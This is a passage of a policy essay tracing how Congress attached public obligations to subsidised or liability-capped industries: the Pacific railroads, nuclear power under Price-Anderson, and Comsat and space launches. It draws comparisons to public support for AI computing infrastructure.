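Congress feared that the looted Union Pacific would never repay its loans, and in March 1873 it ordered the attorney general to sue. The Federal Judicial Center's *Associate Justice Ward Hunt, United States v. Union Pacific Railroad Co* describes how the case failed that year in the federal circuit court in Connecticut. Hunt held that the United States could not sue over a debt owed to someone else. If the directors had robbed anyone, it was the railroad, so only the railroad or its shareholders could sue.

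The Supreme Court agreed in January 1879, in *United States v. Union Pacific Railroad Company*, and rejected every theory the government offered. Because the case had not gone to trial, Justice Samuel Miller had to take the government's allegations as true, and he wrote that if they were, worse frauds "were never perpetrated on a helpless corporation by its managing directors."

The simplest remedy was to return the profits to the railroad. But the railroad's directors, who decided whether it would sue, did not want them back. Miller estimated that people who had taken part owned about nine-tenths of the stock. They would have controlled any money they repaid to the railroad, and would probably have handed it back to themselves.

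The government also sued as a lender whose security was at risk. Miller replied that nothing was overdue yet, because the bonds would not mature until the 1890s. He added that the government had chosen to give up its first mortgage to get the line built faster.

The government's last theory was that it had given the land and bonds in trust for the public and could step in when someone misused them. The U.S. Circuit Court had already ruled that the gifts were absolute. Justice Miller could not identify any beneficiaries of such a trust, apart from cheated shareholders who could bring their own suit. He described the Union Pacific as "but a railroad company" that had made a contract with the government.

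Two justices dissented. Miller's reasoning is hard to fault as contract law, because the fraud violated no condition Congress had set. He noted that Congress could have told the attorney general to seek forfeiture of the charter or dissolution of the company. The 1873 law provided only for recovering money or property to which the railroad or the government was already entitled. The courts therefore had no one to award the money to, although they knew who had taken it.

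### Obligations that came later

By the time Miller ruled, Congress had found a better method, amending the charter. The Thurman Act of May 1878 came sixteen years after the original law and nine years after the two lines had met in Utah. It required the Treasury to keep everything it owed the railroads for government freight, and the railroads to pay more if necessary, until the total reached 25 percent of their net earnings. Part of this went to interest and the rest into a sinking fund, a reserve to pay off the debt when it fell due. A director who voted for a dividend while the company was behind on its payments could go to prison for a year.

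The Union Pacific sued over $5,225.87, half its bill for carrying troops in July 1878. The Supreme Court upheld the act in 1879 in the *Sinking-Fund Cases*. Chief Justice Morrison Waite wrote that Congress could not take back land it had given or demand early repayment, since the United States had to keep its contracts like anyone else. But Congress had reserved the right to amend the charter, so it could regulate the company's finances from then on. He noted that the company had been paying dividends while saving nothing toward debts that would reach about $80 million within twenty years.

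The most useful legal result of the episode was that Congress could impose new duties on a company that had already received all its benefits. This power came from one clause in the 1862 law, repeated in a single sentence in 1864. It didn't make the companies meet their obligations, though. A federal commission's 1888 report, quoted in Trains magazine, found that they had broken nearly all of them and that their management had been "a national disgrace". The government did recover its principal and interest from both main companies, through a foreclosure sale of the Union Pacific in 1897 and a settlement that the Central Pacific finished paying in 1909.

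Shippers had no federal protection against unfair rates until 1887, 25 years after the first Pacific Railroad Act. Those in a town with one railroad had to pay whatever it charged, and a short trip to market could cost twice as much per ton as a longer trip on a route with competition. States tried to regulate rates, but in 1886 the Supreme Court ruled that they could not do so for journeys that crossed state lines. Interstate rates then went unregulated for a few months, until Congress passed the Interstate Commerce Act. The act banned unreasonable rates and undue preference for particular customers or places, and created the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC) to enforce the ban. The Supreme Court ruled in 1897 that the commission could not set rates, and Congress gave it that power in 1906.

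Brookings' *OpenAI floats federal support for AI infrastructure* (2025), by Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, builds on this history. In November 2025 OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, suggested that the government might guarantee the borrowing needed to build AI computing capacity, but used vaguer language after criticism. Wheeler argues that public money for such projects must "finance access, not empires". Under his proposal, owners of subsidized data centers would have to sell computing power on fair and equal terms, the standard railroads had to meet after 1887. Developers would also have access to the data they need and to open distribution channels for reaching customers.

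The argument for some return on public support is sound, but Wheeler overstates the railroad precedent. Shippers suffered because they had only one railroad available. This was also true in towns whose railroad had received no federal land, and the 1887 law covered both subsidized and unsubsidized lines. Companies buying computing power today can choose among several large sellers, although they have fewer choices for advanced chips.

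Rules that guarantee equal access also do not ensure safety. The ICC could make a railroad charge two farmers the same rate, but this did not protect the brakeman who stood between the cars to couple them. With AI, the two aims may even conflict, since a data center operator required to serve everyone on equal terms may find it harder to refuse a customer it suspects of planning something dangerous.

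Coupling cars was among the most dangerous jobs on the railroad. The worker guided an iron link into a slot as the cars came together and then dropped in a pin. In the year to June 1893, the ICC counted 2,727 railroad workers killed and 31,729 injured, or one death for every 320 employees. Coupling accounted for 433 of the deaths and more than 11,000 of the injuries.

Congress passed the Safety Appliance Act in March 1893, 31 years after the first Pacific railroad law. It required train brakes that the engineer could control and couplers that locked on impact. Railroads had until 1898 to comply, and the ICC extended the deadline to August 1900. That month a brakeman named Johnson tried to couple an engine to a dining car at Promontory, Utah, where the Union Pacific and Central Pacific had met in 1869. The engine and the car had automatic couplers of different makes that would not lock together,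 and his hand was crushed so badly that he lost it. The lower courts ruled that the railroad had complied with the law, but the Supreme Court held in 1904 that the couplers had to work with each other.

Coupling deaths fell sharply after the act. Total deaths did not, reaching 4,534 in 1907, though the workforce had roughly doubled by then.

Congress could not reasonably have required automatic couplers or air brakes in 1862, because nobody had yet made them practical for railroads. But both were on sale by the mid-1870s, and in 1878 Congress rewrote the companies' charters to protect its loan. It could have required the equipment then to protect brakemen, but did not do so until 1893.

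Injured workers had to wait longest for a fair chance at compensation. Under the common law, a worker usually lost if a fellow employee had caused the accident, if he had been slightly careless, or if he had known the job was dangerous. Congress first tried to change this in 1906, but the Supreme Court struck down that law in January 1908 because it also covered workers outside interstate commerce. Congress passed the Federal Employers' Liability Act that April, 46 years after the first Pacific railroad law. The act made railroads liable for their employees' negligence and reduced a careless worker's damages instead of denying them entirely. If the railroad had broken a safety law, the worker's carelessness did not reduce his damages.

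### The Oregon and California Railroad

The government did enforce a condition on one land grant. In 1866 Congress offered land for a line from Portland to the California border, and in 1869 it required the company to sell only to actual settlers, at most 160 acres each, for no more than $2.50 an acre. But much of the land was thick Douglas fir forest, worth far more to lumber companies than to farmers. The Oregon and California Railroad, later part of the Southern Pacific system, sold large tracts to timber buyers, often above the price limit. In 1903 it stopped selling and kept the rest.

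In 1908, Congress told the attorney general to sue the railroad, 39 years after setting limits on its land sales. The trial judge ordered the company to forfeit the unsold land. The Supreme Court overturned the forfeiture in 1915 because Congress had not written the limits so that breaking them would end the company's title. But the justices held that the limits were binding promises, and they barred the company from selling any more land until Congress had time to act. In 1916, Congress took back more than two million acres and paid the company $2.50 an acre, the most the original bargain had allowed it to make.

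The Union Pacific's settler clause failed because the company could avoid it by mortgaging the land. The Oregon clause specified the buyer, the acreage and the price, which left little room for dispute. Few settlers benefited from the victory, and most of the recovered land remains federal forest. The Oregon clause worked as a clawback, a term that lets a government recover its support when a condition is broken, but Congress had to add the recovery provision 47 years later. Federal agencies that lease land to data center developers today are in a stronger position because they still own the land.

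### Was the subsidy worth its cost?

Economic historians have argued about federal aid to the Pacific railroads since 1960, when Fogel published a study of the Union Pacific. He estimated that in the 1870s the railroad earned about 11.6 percent a year on what it had cost to build, while the return to the country as a whole was about 30 percent. Most of the difference came from rising land values along the route, which benefited farmers and other landowners. On these figures the line was well worth building, even though private investors had been right to hesitate. This supports some kind of aid but not the form Congress chose, and Fogel thought the government could have avoided much of the waste and corruption by building the railroad itself.

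Lloyd Mercer, who studied the land-grant railroads in the 1970s and 1980s, agreed that the public gained but concluded that the Central Pacific would have beaten the ordinary market return without any federal aid. If so, taxpayers gave away millions of acres unnecessarily. But Mercer used the railroad's actual earnings, which investors in 1862 had to guess, in the middle of a war, for a line across mountains that nobody had yet surveyed properly. The failure to sell the Union Pacific's stock on the 1862 terms suggests that investors would not have built the line then without help.

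White takes a much harsher view in *Railroaded*, arguing that the western lines were built decades before there was enough traffic to support them, and that the results included repeated bankruptcies, financial panics and ruined land. This does not quite contradict Fogel, who studied only one railroad, the best-placed one. Defenders of the grants also point to the cheap transport the government got in return. A House committee estimated in 1945 that reduced federal rates on land-grant railroads across the country had been worth more than $900 million, about twice what the railroads had made from the land. Much of that came from military traffic in the two world wars, which nobody had in mind in 1862.

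Fogel's 30 percent estimate probably overstates the gain, because some of the farmers who made Nebraska land valuable would otherwise have farmed somewhere else. It also leaves out losses that never showed up in land prices, including those of the Pawnee, Lakota and Cheyenne, who lost hunting grounds along the route, and those of the families of men who died building the line.

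## Nuclear power and the capped liability of its operators

Unlike investors in the Pacific railroads, companies considering nuclear power in the 1950s worried about losing far more than the money they put in, because one bad accident could leave a firm owing many times what it was worth.

Congress made atomic energy a government monopoly in 1946. In 1954 it let private companies build and own reactors under license from the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), but few wanted to. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote in the Supreme Court's *Duke Power* decision that utilities and equipment makers had told Congress in 1956 and 1957 that they would not take part without a limit on their liability. Some members of Congress wanted the government to build the plants itself, but the House voted that idea down in 1956.

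### The accident that insurers would not cover

While Congress's atomic energy committee was considering the industry's request, it asked for an estimate of how bad an accident could be. Brookhaven National Laboratory produced one in 1957. The Atomic Energy Commission's *Theoretical Possibilities and Consequences of Major Accidents in Large Nuclear Power Plants*, better known as WASH-740, assumed a reactor of 500 thermal megawatts, which is small by today's standards. In the worst case, the reactor suddenly lost its coolant, and both the emergency cooling and the containment building failed. The study estimated that this would cause 3,400 deaths and $7 billion in property damage, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, and 43,000 injuries, according to the Environment & Society Portal's *The Brookhaven Report (WASH-740)*.

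The AEC considered such an accident extremely unlikely, but it based this judgment on a poll of experts because nobody had run enough reactors for long enough to calculate the odds. In 1965 its researchers updated the study and projected much greater harm, including 45,000 deaths and $17 billion in damage. The AEC did not release that work until 1973.

In 1957 private insurers offered about $60 million of cover per plant, less than 1 percent of the $7 billion in property damage that the Atomic Energy Commission estimated a worst-case accident could cause. Insurers had no accident record to base premiums on, and a company that built a reactor anyway would have risked all its assets.

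### How the layers work

The Price-Anderson Act of September 1957 required reactor operators to buy as much liability insurance as private insurers would sell, which was $60 million. If an accident caused more damage than that, the government would pay up to another $500 million. No one was liable for damage above $560 million. The government charged operators $30 a year per thousand kilowatts of thermal capacity for its cover, so the operator of the reactor in WASH-740 would have paid $15,000 a year for $500 million of cover.

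The protection also covered others who might be liable for an accident. The Department of Energy's *Price-Anderson Act Report to Congress* (2023) cites an example from the Senate in 1957, in which an airline neglects an engine, its plane crashes into a reactor, and the Act covers the airline too. This meant that victims could be paid without first having to work out which company was to blame.

In 1975 Congress began moving the government's share of accident compensation onto the industry. Each reactor owner had to promise to pay up to $5 million after an accident at any plant in the country. As more reactors opened, these promises replaced the government's share, which ended for large reactors in 1982. Congress raised the owners' contributions steeply in 1988.

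| Who pays after an accident at a large reactor | 1957 | 1978 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plant's private insurance | $60 million | $140 million | $500 million |
| All reactor owners together | Nothing | $315 million | $15.8 billion |
| The federal government | $500 million | $105 million | Nothing unless Congress votes it |
| Limit on liability | $560 million | $560 million | $16.3 billion |

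The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over the AEC's licensing work in 1975, and its *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* gives the current figures. The average premium for the $500 million policy is about $1.1 million a year for a site with one reactor. If damages exceeded $500 million, the owners of 95 reactors would each owe up to $158 million per reactor, plus a 5 percent surcharge if the money ran short. They pay nothing into this second layer before an accident, so the "pool" that people describe is a set of promises to pay rather than an existing fund.

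The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) reports that damages from the 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan have exceeded $90 billion. If an accident at one U.S. reactor did $90 billion of damage to the public, the plant's insurer would pay the first $500 million. Operators would then owe $165.9 million for each of the 95 reactors, or about $15.8 billion, for a total of $16.3 billion. That would cover 18 percent of victims' losses and leave $73.7 billion uncovered.

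Even the 18 percent would come slowly. The law limits each reactor's payments to $24.7 million a year, so the owners would take nearly seven years to pay in full unless the government advanced the money. The operator that caused the accident would owe the same $165.9 million as everyone else, about a fifth of 1 percent of the harm. (Fukushima involved three reactors. The Congressional Research Service calculates that the limit for three simultaneous releases at one American site would be $47.8 billion, since each would trigger its own round of payments.)

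Congress would have to decide what to do about damages above the liability limit. The Price-Anderson Act commits it to take whatever action it finds necessary to provide "full and prompt compensation", and the president must send it a plan within 90 days of a court's finding that damages may exceed the limit. But the Act does not specify where the money would come from, and one Congress cannot force a later one to vote for it.

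### What the public got in return

The federal government supervises nuclear power more closely than almost any other industry. Operators need a license to build a plant and further permission to run it, and NRC inspectors work full time at every operating site. Unlike the railroads' government directors, the agency can act without anyone else's vote. It can order a reactor to shut down, as it did at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania in 1987 after learning that control room operators had been sleeping on duty.

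The NRC rarely fines companies much. Its *Enforcement Program Annual Report* for 2024 counts 73 escalated enforcement actions against all its licensees. The NRC proposed fines in 14 of them, totaling $188,000. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Annual Enforcement Report Shows Slight Decline in Escalated Enforcement Actions* (2026) reports 12 fines for 2025. The NRC sees the many cases without a fine as a good sign that companies are finding and fixing their own violations. A forced shutdown is the more serious threat, since it can cost the owner of a large reactor roughly a million dollars a day.

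In the fall of 2001, NRC staff drafted an order to close the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio for an inspection, but the agency then let the plant run until February 2002. Workers soon found that leaking boric acid had eaten a hole through the thick steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin stainless steel lining holding in the coolant. The NRC nearly missed the damage even though it was responsible for overseeing the plant and had the power to shut it down. Its inspector general concluded that the agency had delayed largely to spare the owner the cost of an early shutdown.

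Inspection may also get lighter. A 2025 executive order directed the NRC to revise its inspection program to "reduce unnecessary burdens", and NRC staff have proposed changes in response. The Act does not tie the liability cap to the rigor of inspection. Reactors keep their protection for as long as they run, and in 2024 Congress extended the program to new reactors licensed through 2065.

If the NRC declares an accident an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", meaning one with substantial effects off the site, the operator cannot argue that it took proper care or that the victim was careless. Victims still have to prove that the accident caused their injury, which is hard for cancers that may appear decades later and look like any other. The federal district court for the area where the accident happened hears all the claims. It has to approve a plan for dividing the money before more than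 15 percent is paid out, so that early claimants do not use up what later ones will need.

Because the Act covers nuclear claims, every ordinary property and liability policy in the United States excludes them, and a family living beside a plant cannot buy its own protection against losses above the cap.

### *Duke Power* and Three Mile Island

In 1973 an environmental group, a labor organization and 40 people who lived near two plants that Duke Power was building in North and South Carolina sued to have the cap declared unconstitutional. They won at first. The Environmental Law Reporter's *Carolina Environmental Study Group, Inc. v. United States Atomic Energy Commission* (1977) summarizes the trial judge's view that the cap irrationally made a few citizens bear the cost of nuclear accidents. He also found that the $560 million cap bore no rational relation to the possible losses, encouraged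 carelessness, and gave victims nothing in exchange for the rights they lost.

The Supreme Court reversed him in June 1978. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Duke Power Co. v. Carolina Environmental Study Group, Inc* (1978) gives these reasons:

- Private companies would not have built reactors without a cap, so it served a legitimate purpose.
- Any figure would have been somewhat arbitrary. An accident above $560 million was extremely unlikely, and Congress had promised to act if one happened.
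- Victims had received a fair substitute for the right to sue for everything. They had an assured fund and did not have to prove fault, while an ordinary lawsuit might have exhausted the utility's money early.
- The cap did not weaken licensing, and the utility itself would probably suffer the largest damages, which was reason enough to be careful.

The third reason is the strongest. Victims who could sue a bankrupt utility for $7 billion would collect little of it, and $560 million may well have been more than they could have collected from many utilities of the time. The second reason depends heavily on an unknown probability and a promise that courts could not enforce.

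The last reason was tested within a year, when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979. Insurance adjusters gave evacuated families money for living expenses and asked them to return whatever they did not use, and some sent back several thousand dollars in all. The insurers also repaid lost wages to more than 600 individuals and families and settled a class action over economic losses. By the time the last lawsuit ended in 2003, they had paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, within the $140 million first layer. No American nuclear accident has led to payments beyond that layer. Cleaning up the damaged reactor cost nearly $1 billion.

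Burger was therefore right about Three Mile Island, where the utility lost more than ten times what the public received. But this was because the containment held. When a large release escapes, as in WASH-740's scenarios or at Fukushima, most of the damage falls on other people. Since Three Mile Island, the NRC has also required operators to insure against their own cleanup costs, now for at least $1.06 billion, which removes part of the loss that Burger expected to keep them careful.

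The Three Mile Island accident did not test the waiver of defenses, because the NRC decided in 1980 that it was not an extraordinary nuclear occurrence.

### Energy Department contractors

The Department of Energy owns the country's nuclear weapons plants and most of its national laboratories, and it hires companies and universities to run nearly all of them. The government has promised to cover such contractors' liability since it began building the atomic bomb in the 1940s. The Price-Anderson Act extended the promise, and since 1988 the department has had to include it in every contract that involves a risk of nuclear accident. The limit on this coverage was $16.6 billion after the 2023 inflation adjustment. Contractors buy no nuclear insurance, and taxpayers pay from the first dollar.

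The department's 2023 report confirms that the indemnity covers even a contractor's gross negligence or willful misconduct. Congress considered excluding such cases in 1957 and again before 1988, and declined both times, according to Brown (2021), in *Legislative History of Government Contractor Indemnification Under the Price-Anderson Act*, a study for a group of the contractors. There is good reason to pay victims however badly the contractor behaved, but that doesn't explain why the government shouldn't then recover the money from the contractor, which Congress also rejected. Contractors said they would refuse the work without full protection, and Brown thinks the department would then have had to rely on federal employees or on less competent, "judgment-proof" firms.

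Rockwell International ran Rocky Flats, a plant near Denver that made plutonium parts for bombs, until 1989. It pleaded guilty to environmental crimes in 1992 and paid an $18.5 million fine. Neighbors sued Rockwell and an earlier contractor over plutonium on their land, and the companies settled for $375 million in 2016. The government bore that cost under the indemnity. At the Hanford site in Washington State, several thousand people sued over emissions that began in the 1940s. Contractors there also argued that they had only followed the government's instructions, but a federal appeals court rejected this defense in 2008, partly because the government would be paying anyway.

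In 1988 Congress let the Department of Energy fine contractors for breaking nuclear safety rules and made deliberate violations a crime, but it did not make contractors share the cost of accidents. It exempted seven named institutions from the fines. Congress ended those exemptions in 2005, but a nonprofit's fines still cannot exceed the fee it earns in a year.

The department has used the power regularly, though the amounts are small. In 2004 it proposed a $522,500 fine against Kaiser-Hill, which was dismantling Rocky Flats, after a fire and a ventilation failure that spread radioactive material through several rooms, according to EHS Today's *DOE Cites Kaiser-Hill Co. for Nuclear Safety Rule Violations* (2004). The Department of Energy (2021) told Congress that in fiscal 2020 it issued one notice of violation and cut the contractor's fee instead of fining it. The department's *Fiscal Year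 2025 Year-End Report* (2025) lists 18 enforcement outcomes across nuclear safety, worker safety and information security, ten of which were only warning letters.

The best-documented recent case is from Y-12, the weapons plant in Tennessee that handles enriched uranium. In April 2023 workers were taking apart an old machine when one of them objected that the sludge in its pipes was fissile, meaning it could sustain a nuclear chain reaction. The worker was not qualified to handle such material and asked to pause. Supervisors wrongly said the sludge was not fissile and told the crew to continue. They responded in much the same way to a second request. Workers drained liquid from the machine into a five-gallon bucket instead of the narrow bottles that keep uranium in a safe shape. The officer responsible for preventing chain reactions did not hear about it until three days later.

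The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy that runs the nuclear weapons plants, calculated a fine of $1,020,000 but dropped it because the agency had already withheld $1,056,544 of the contractor's fee (NNSA, *Preliminary Notice of Violation*, 2024).

A fee cut costs the contractor as much as a fine, so the change of method did not spare the company. The penalty also worked where liability could not have, because nobody was hurt and so no one could sue. But $1 million is small next to a promise of up to $16.6 billion, and the NNSA, which decided on the penalty, is also the contractor's customer. The department says that its separate enforcement office balances managers' concern for schedules and budgets, but the NNSA itself decides whether to penalize its contractors. The enforcement office can also be slow. In January 2026 it issued its *Final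 Notice of Violation, Mid-America Conversion Services, LLC* (2026) for failures that occurred between 2019 and 2022.

### Is the cap a hidden subsidy?

Critics have long said that the cap lets nuclear companies avoid paying for the risk they create. Some people who wrote to the Energy Department for its 2023 report called the cap "corporate welfare" that makes nuclear power look cheaper, relative to renewable energy, than it really is.

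The annual subsidy for a reactor is the chance of an accident each year multiplied by the damage above the cap. In the $90 billion example, $73.7 billion is above the cap. If a reactor has a one in 100,000 chance of such an accident each year, the subsidy is about $737,000 a year. At one in 10,000, it is about $7.4 million. Nobody can tell from experience which probability is more accurate, because the United States has never had an accident close to that size.

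Published estimates of the cap's value vary even more. The economists Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell calculated in 1990 that it was worth about $22 million a year per reactor under the 1988 rules. Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes corrected their method in 1998 and got roughly a tenth of that. In 2008 the Congressional Budget Office estimated about $600,000 a year per reactor. For today's 95 reactors, these estimates range from about $57 million to $2.1 billion a year, before adjusting for inflation.

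The low estimates seem more plausible for reactors with strong containment buildings. But if the cap is worth only $600,000 a year to a plant that sells hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of electricity, it is odd that companies still call it a condition for building new ones. Most likely, owners and lenders care much more about a tiny chance of ruin than its average cost would suggest. If so, the cap strongly affects decisions about what to build, even though it costs the public little in an average year.

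The cap's defenders reply that mutual liability makes operators more careful, and this effect also attracts people who want to copy the scheme for AI. An accident at any large reactor could cost every owner up to $165.9 million for each reactor it owns, so owners have a reason to police one another. They do this through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which the utilities set up in December 1979. It sends experienced staff from one company to inspect another's plants and compares the results in front of the companies' chief executives. After the Peach Bottom shutdown, it pressed the owner's board so hard that the company's top executives left.

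That is good evidence that nuclear companies can discipline one another, but weaker evidence that the insurance scheme makes them do it. When they founded the institute, each owner would have owed only $5 million per reactor for another company's accident. They had more to fear from a second Three Mile Island, which might have led the government to close all their plants. The institute also keeps its inspection reports confidential, so outsiders cannot judge how well it works. It failed to catch the corrosion at Davis-Besse.

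Small reactors, those that generate less than 100 megawatts of electricity, are exempt from mutual liability. A plant with six of the 77-megawatt reactors designed by the American company NuScale would need at most $74 million of insurance for the whole site. The federal government would cover damage above that up to a total of $560 million, where liability would end. Both the arrangement and the limit date from 1957. If Congress had adjusted the limit for inflation, it would be more than $6 billion today.

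## Comsat and private space launch

While Congress was drawing private utilities into nuclear power, it had to decide who should own communications satellites. In the summer of 1960 AT&T, the telephone company that carried almost all international calls from the United States, told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) that it planned a worldwide satellite system. The federal government had paid for much of the research and controlled every American rocket that could put a satellite in orbit, so AT&T could not launch the system without the government's help.

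In April 1961, two days after Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space, President Kennedy asked his aides how the United States could win the space race. Vice President Lyndon Johnson's report recommended a moon landing and a global satellite network, and Kennedy announced both in May.

Officials spent much of 1961 arguing about who should own the satellite network, as Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) recounts. The Defense Department preferred a private company because it expected a public one to need slow legislation. The State Department wanted a public body that could negotiate with foreign governments, and the Justice Department feared a monopoly. AT&T's plan relied on many medium-orbit satellites and expensive ground stations. That suited the busy routes between America and Europe but would have done little for the poorer countries Kennedy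 hoped to win over from the Soviet Union. The administration compromised on a new private company, later known as Comsat, which Congress would create and federal agencies would regulate.

### The "giveaway"

Ten Democratic senators fought the bill through the summer of 1962. Wayne Morse of Oregon led a seven-day filibuster, and Time's *The Congress* reported the group's charge that the bill was a "giveaway", mainly to AT&T. A year later The Harvard Crimson repeated the argument that the company had received billions of dollars in taxpayer-funded research for free.

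On August 13 the Senate voted 56 to 19 against an amendment by Albert Gore of Tennessee that would have required the State Department to conduct or supervise all foreign agreements about the satellites. The next day it ended the filibuster by 63 to 27, three votes more than it needed. Morse then proposed that a government agency own the system, but senators shelved the idea by 73 to 13, according to the roll-call database Voteview.

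The opponents were right about the research, because Congress made Comsat pay for its launches but not for the earlier work that had made satellites possible. The Treasury also got no share of the profits. Congress instead expected the public to benefit through cheaper calls, and told the FCC to make sure that any savings from satellites were passed on in telephone rates. Investors seem to have thought the terms were good, since Comsat's first share offering, in 1964, raised $200 million and attracted more buyers than there were shares.

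The senators exaggerated AT&T's control. It bought more than a quarter of the first shares, but the Communications Satellite Act of 1962 kept any single telephone company well short of a majority on the board.

| Who | Power over Comsat |
|---|---|
| Telephone and telegraph carriers | Could own up to half the shares and elected six of the 15 directors. No carrier could vote for more than three. |
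| Other shareholders | Elected six directors. None could own more than 10 percent of the voting shares. |
| The president | Appointed three directors, with the Senate's consent |
| FCC | Regulated rates, approved the satellites' technical design, and had to approve borrowing and later share issues |
| NASA | Sold Comsat its launches and advised the FCC on technical matters |
| State Department | Received notice of Comsat's foreign negotiations and advised it on foreign policy |
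| Attorney general | Could ask a federal court to stop Comsat from breaking the Act or acting against its stated purposes |

The attorney general's power to sue Comsat was an improvement on the Pacific railroad laws, under which the government had lost its suit over Crédit Mobilier. Under the 1962 Act, the government needed only to show that Comsat was acting against the purposes Congress had listed, which included fair access and competition. Congress also kept the right to amend or repeal the Act at any time.

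The presidential directors were weaker than their railroad predecessors because Congress gave them no duty to inspect or report. The other twelve directors could also outvote them. The company did have to send Congress and the president an annual report.

Nearly all the government's supervision of Comsat under the Communications Satellite Act of 1962 concerned prices, competition and diplomacy. The Act has no provision on who would pay if a satellite or its rocket injured someone.

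### Public duties and private status

Congress declared in the Act that Comsat would not be "an agency or establishment of the United States Government." It used the same wording in 1970 for Amtrak, the national passenger railroad, and in 1995 the Supreme Court had to decide what legal effect that wording had. Michael Lebron, who made billboard displays about public issues, had sued under the First Amendment after Amtrak rejected his display for New York's Pennsylvania Station because it was political. The First Amendment restricts the government but does not stop private companies from refusing a display.

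In *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation* (1995), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 8–1 for Lebron. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that a corporation is part of the government for First Amendment purposes if the government creates it by special law to further governmental objectives and keeps permanent authority to appoint a majority of its directors. Congress can decide by statute whether such a company has sovereign immunity or must follow the rules for federal agencies, but it cannot remove citizens' constitutional rights by calling the company private. Otherwise, Scalia pointed out, a state could bring back segregated trains by running them through a state-owned Amtrak.

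Justice Sandra Day O'Connor dissented, mainly because Lebron had told the lower courts that he was not claiming Amtrak was a government agency. In 2015 the Court again held that Amtrak was governmental, this time in a dispute over its role in writing performance standards for railroads, according to Jurist's *Supreme Court rules Amtrak is government entity, punts on regulatory power* (2015).

Comsat meets the first two parts of Scalia's test but fails the third, because the president chose only three of its directors. The Supreme Court pointed this out itself, and also noted that Comsat had raised all its money privately. The rule is easy to apply but also easy to avoid, because a government can keep a company free of constitutional limits by controlling one board seat less than a majority. Courts can still treat a particular decision as the government's if officials forced the company to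 make it, but the victim has to prove that each time. The rule also would not reach most companies that the government merely invests in. A 50 percent federal stake in an AI company, as Senator Sanders has proposed, would probably not be enough, since Congress did not create the company.

In 1964 the United States and ten other countries set up the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization, or Intelsat, to own the global satellite system. Each member government could name a company or agency, called its signatory, to invest and vote on its behalf, and the United States named Comsat. Comsat was also the only seller of Intelsat's capacity to American phone companies, so it represented the country in the body that decided whether its own competitors could operate.

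One of those competitors, PanAmSat, owned the first private international communications satellite. It sued in the late 1980s, alleging that Comsat and other signatories had passed a resolution to boycott rival systems, dragged out the consultations required for new systems, and set prices without regard to cost. In *Alpha Lyracom Space Communications, Inc. v. Communications Satellite Corporation* (1991), the federal appeals court in New York held that Comsat was immune from antitrust suits over anything it did as a signatory.

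The immunity came from a 1976 agreement between the United States and Intelsat that protected "the representatives of the Parties and of the Signatories". PanAmSat argued that this covered only the people who attended the meetings. The judges conceded that the argument had some force, but they thought it would be odd to protect the governments, Intelsat and the individual delegates but not the signatories. Their better reason was that the executive branch had been instructing Comsat on its Intelsat work since a 1978 order, and Congress could not have meant the company to risk an antitrust judgment by obeying.

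Immunity is fair when a company is following a government instruction, but Comsat's covered whatever it did as the US signatory to Intelsat, whether or not any official had told it to. The court let PanAmSat refile with complaints about Comsat's separate business of selling capacity to American carriers, but it lost again. In 1997 the Second Circuit agreed that PanAmSat could neither rely on the boycott resolution nor demand documents about it. Intelsat had its own immunity from competition law in 45 member countries, by the OECD's count, and sovereign immunity protected the United States. PanAmSat therefore had nobody to sue over the boycott, even if everything it alleged was true.

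Together, the two rulings meant that the Constitution did not bind Comsat because it was private, while antitrust law did not apply to much of what it did because of its official role. No court had to consider both statuses in one case.

Congress partly fixed this in 2000. Under 47 USC 765a, Comsat has no immunity as a signatory for acts from March 17 of that year, unless it was carrying out a "specific, written instruction of the United States". Any judgment against it as signatory is limited to its ownership share in Intelsat. The written-instruction rule seems well designed, because it makes the company liable for its own choices and leaves a document showing which decisions the government made. But a competitor hurt by an instructed act still cannot recover from Comsat. The change came too late to matter much, because Intelsat became an ordinary company in 2001 and the sections of law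 that created Comsat lapsed in 2005.

### Who answers for a private spacecraft

International law dealt with the question the 1962 Act had left out. In June 1962, while Congress was debating Comsat, the Soviet Union proposed at the United Nations that only governments should operate in space. The United States would not accept a rule that made Comsat illegal. The two sides compromised in Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which allows companies to operate in space but makes their governments internationally responsible for what they do and requires those governments to provide "authorization and continuing supervision".

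This rule is unusual because, under ordinary international law, a government is responsible for a private company's conduct only if it directed the conduct or failed in a duty of its own, such as taking reasonable care to prevent the harm. In space, a company's breach of the treaty counts as its government's breach, however careful the government was. A government is therefore responsible even for space companies it lends nothing to, which gives it a reason to supervise them.

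The Liability Convention of 1972 makes the "launching state" liable for damage caused by a space object. A launching state is any country that launches the object, arranges its launch, or provides the territory or facility. More than one country can therefore be liable for the same satellite, and the victim's government can claim the whole amount from any of them. The launching state owes compensation for damage on the ground or to aircraft in flight even if it was not at fault, and the convention sets no limit on the amount. The claimant has to prove fault only when the damage is to another country's spacecraft.

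The convention works between governments, so an injured person depends on a government to bring the claim. If negotiations fail, either side can call for a commission, but its ruling is only a recommendation unless both agreed beforehand to accept it. Canada made the first claim after Cosmos 954, a Soviet satellite carrying a nuclear reactor, broke up over its northern territories in January 1978. The search and cleanup cost about C$14 million. Canada asked for about C$6 million, and in 1981 the Soviet Union paid C$3 million.

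The convention also does not cover damage to the launching state's own citizens. In March 2024, discarded equipment from the International Space Station went through the roof of a house in Naples, Florida, and the family filed a negligence claim with NASA. If the same equipment had hit a house in Mexico, the United States would have owed Mexico compensation regardless of negligence.

### Launch licenses and the federal backstop

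The United States supervises private space launches mostly through licenses. Under a 1984 law, now much amended, an American company needs a license from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to launch anywhere in the world, and a foreign company needs one to launch from American soil. The FAA checks that the expected number of casualties among people not involved in the launch is no more than one in 10,000 per launch, and that no individual bystander faces a risk above one in a million. The agency can also station observers at the launch site, suspend a license, or stop a launch.

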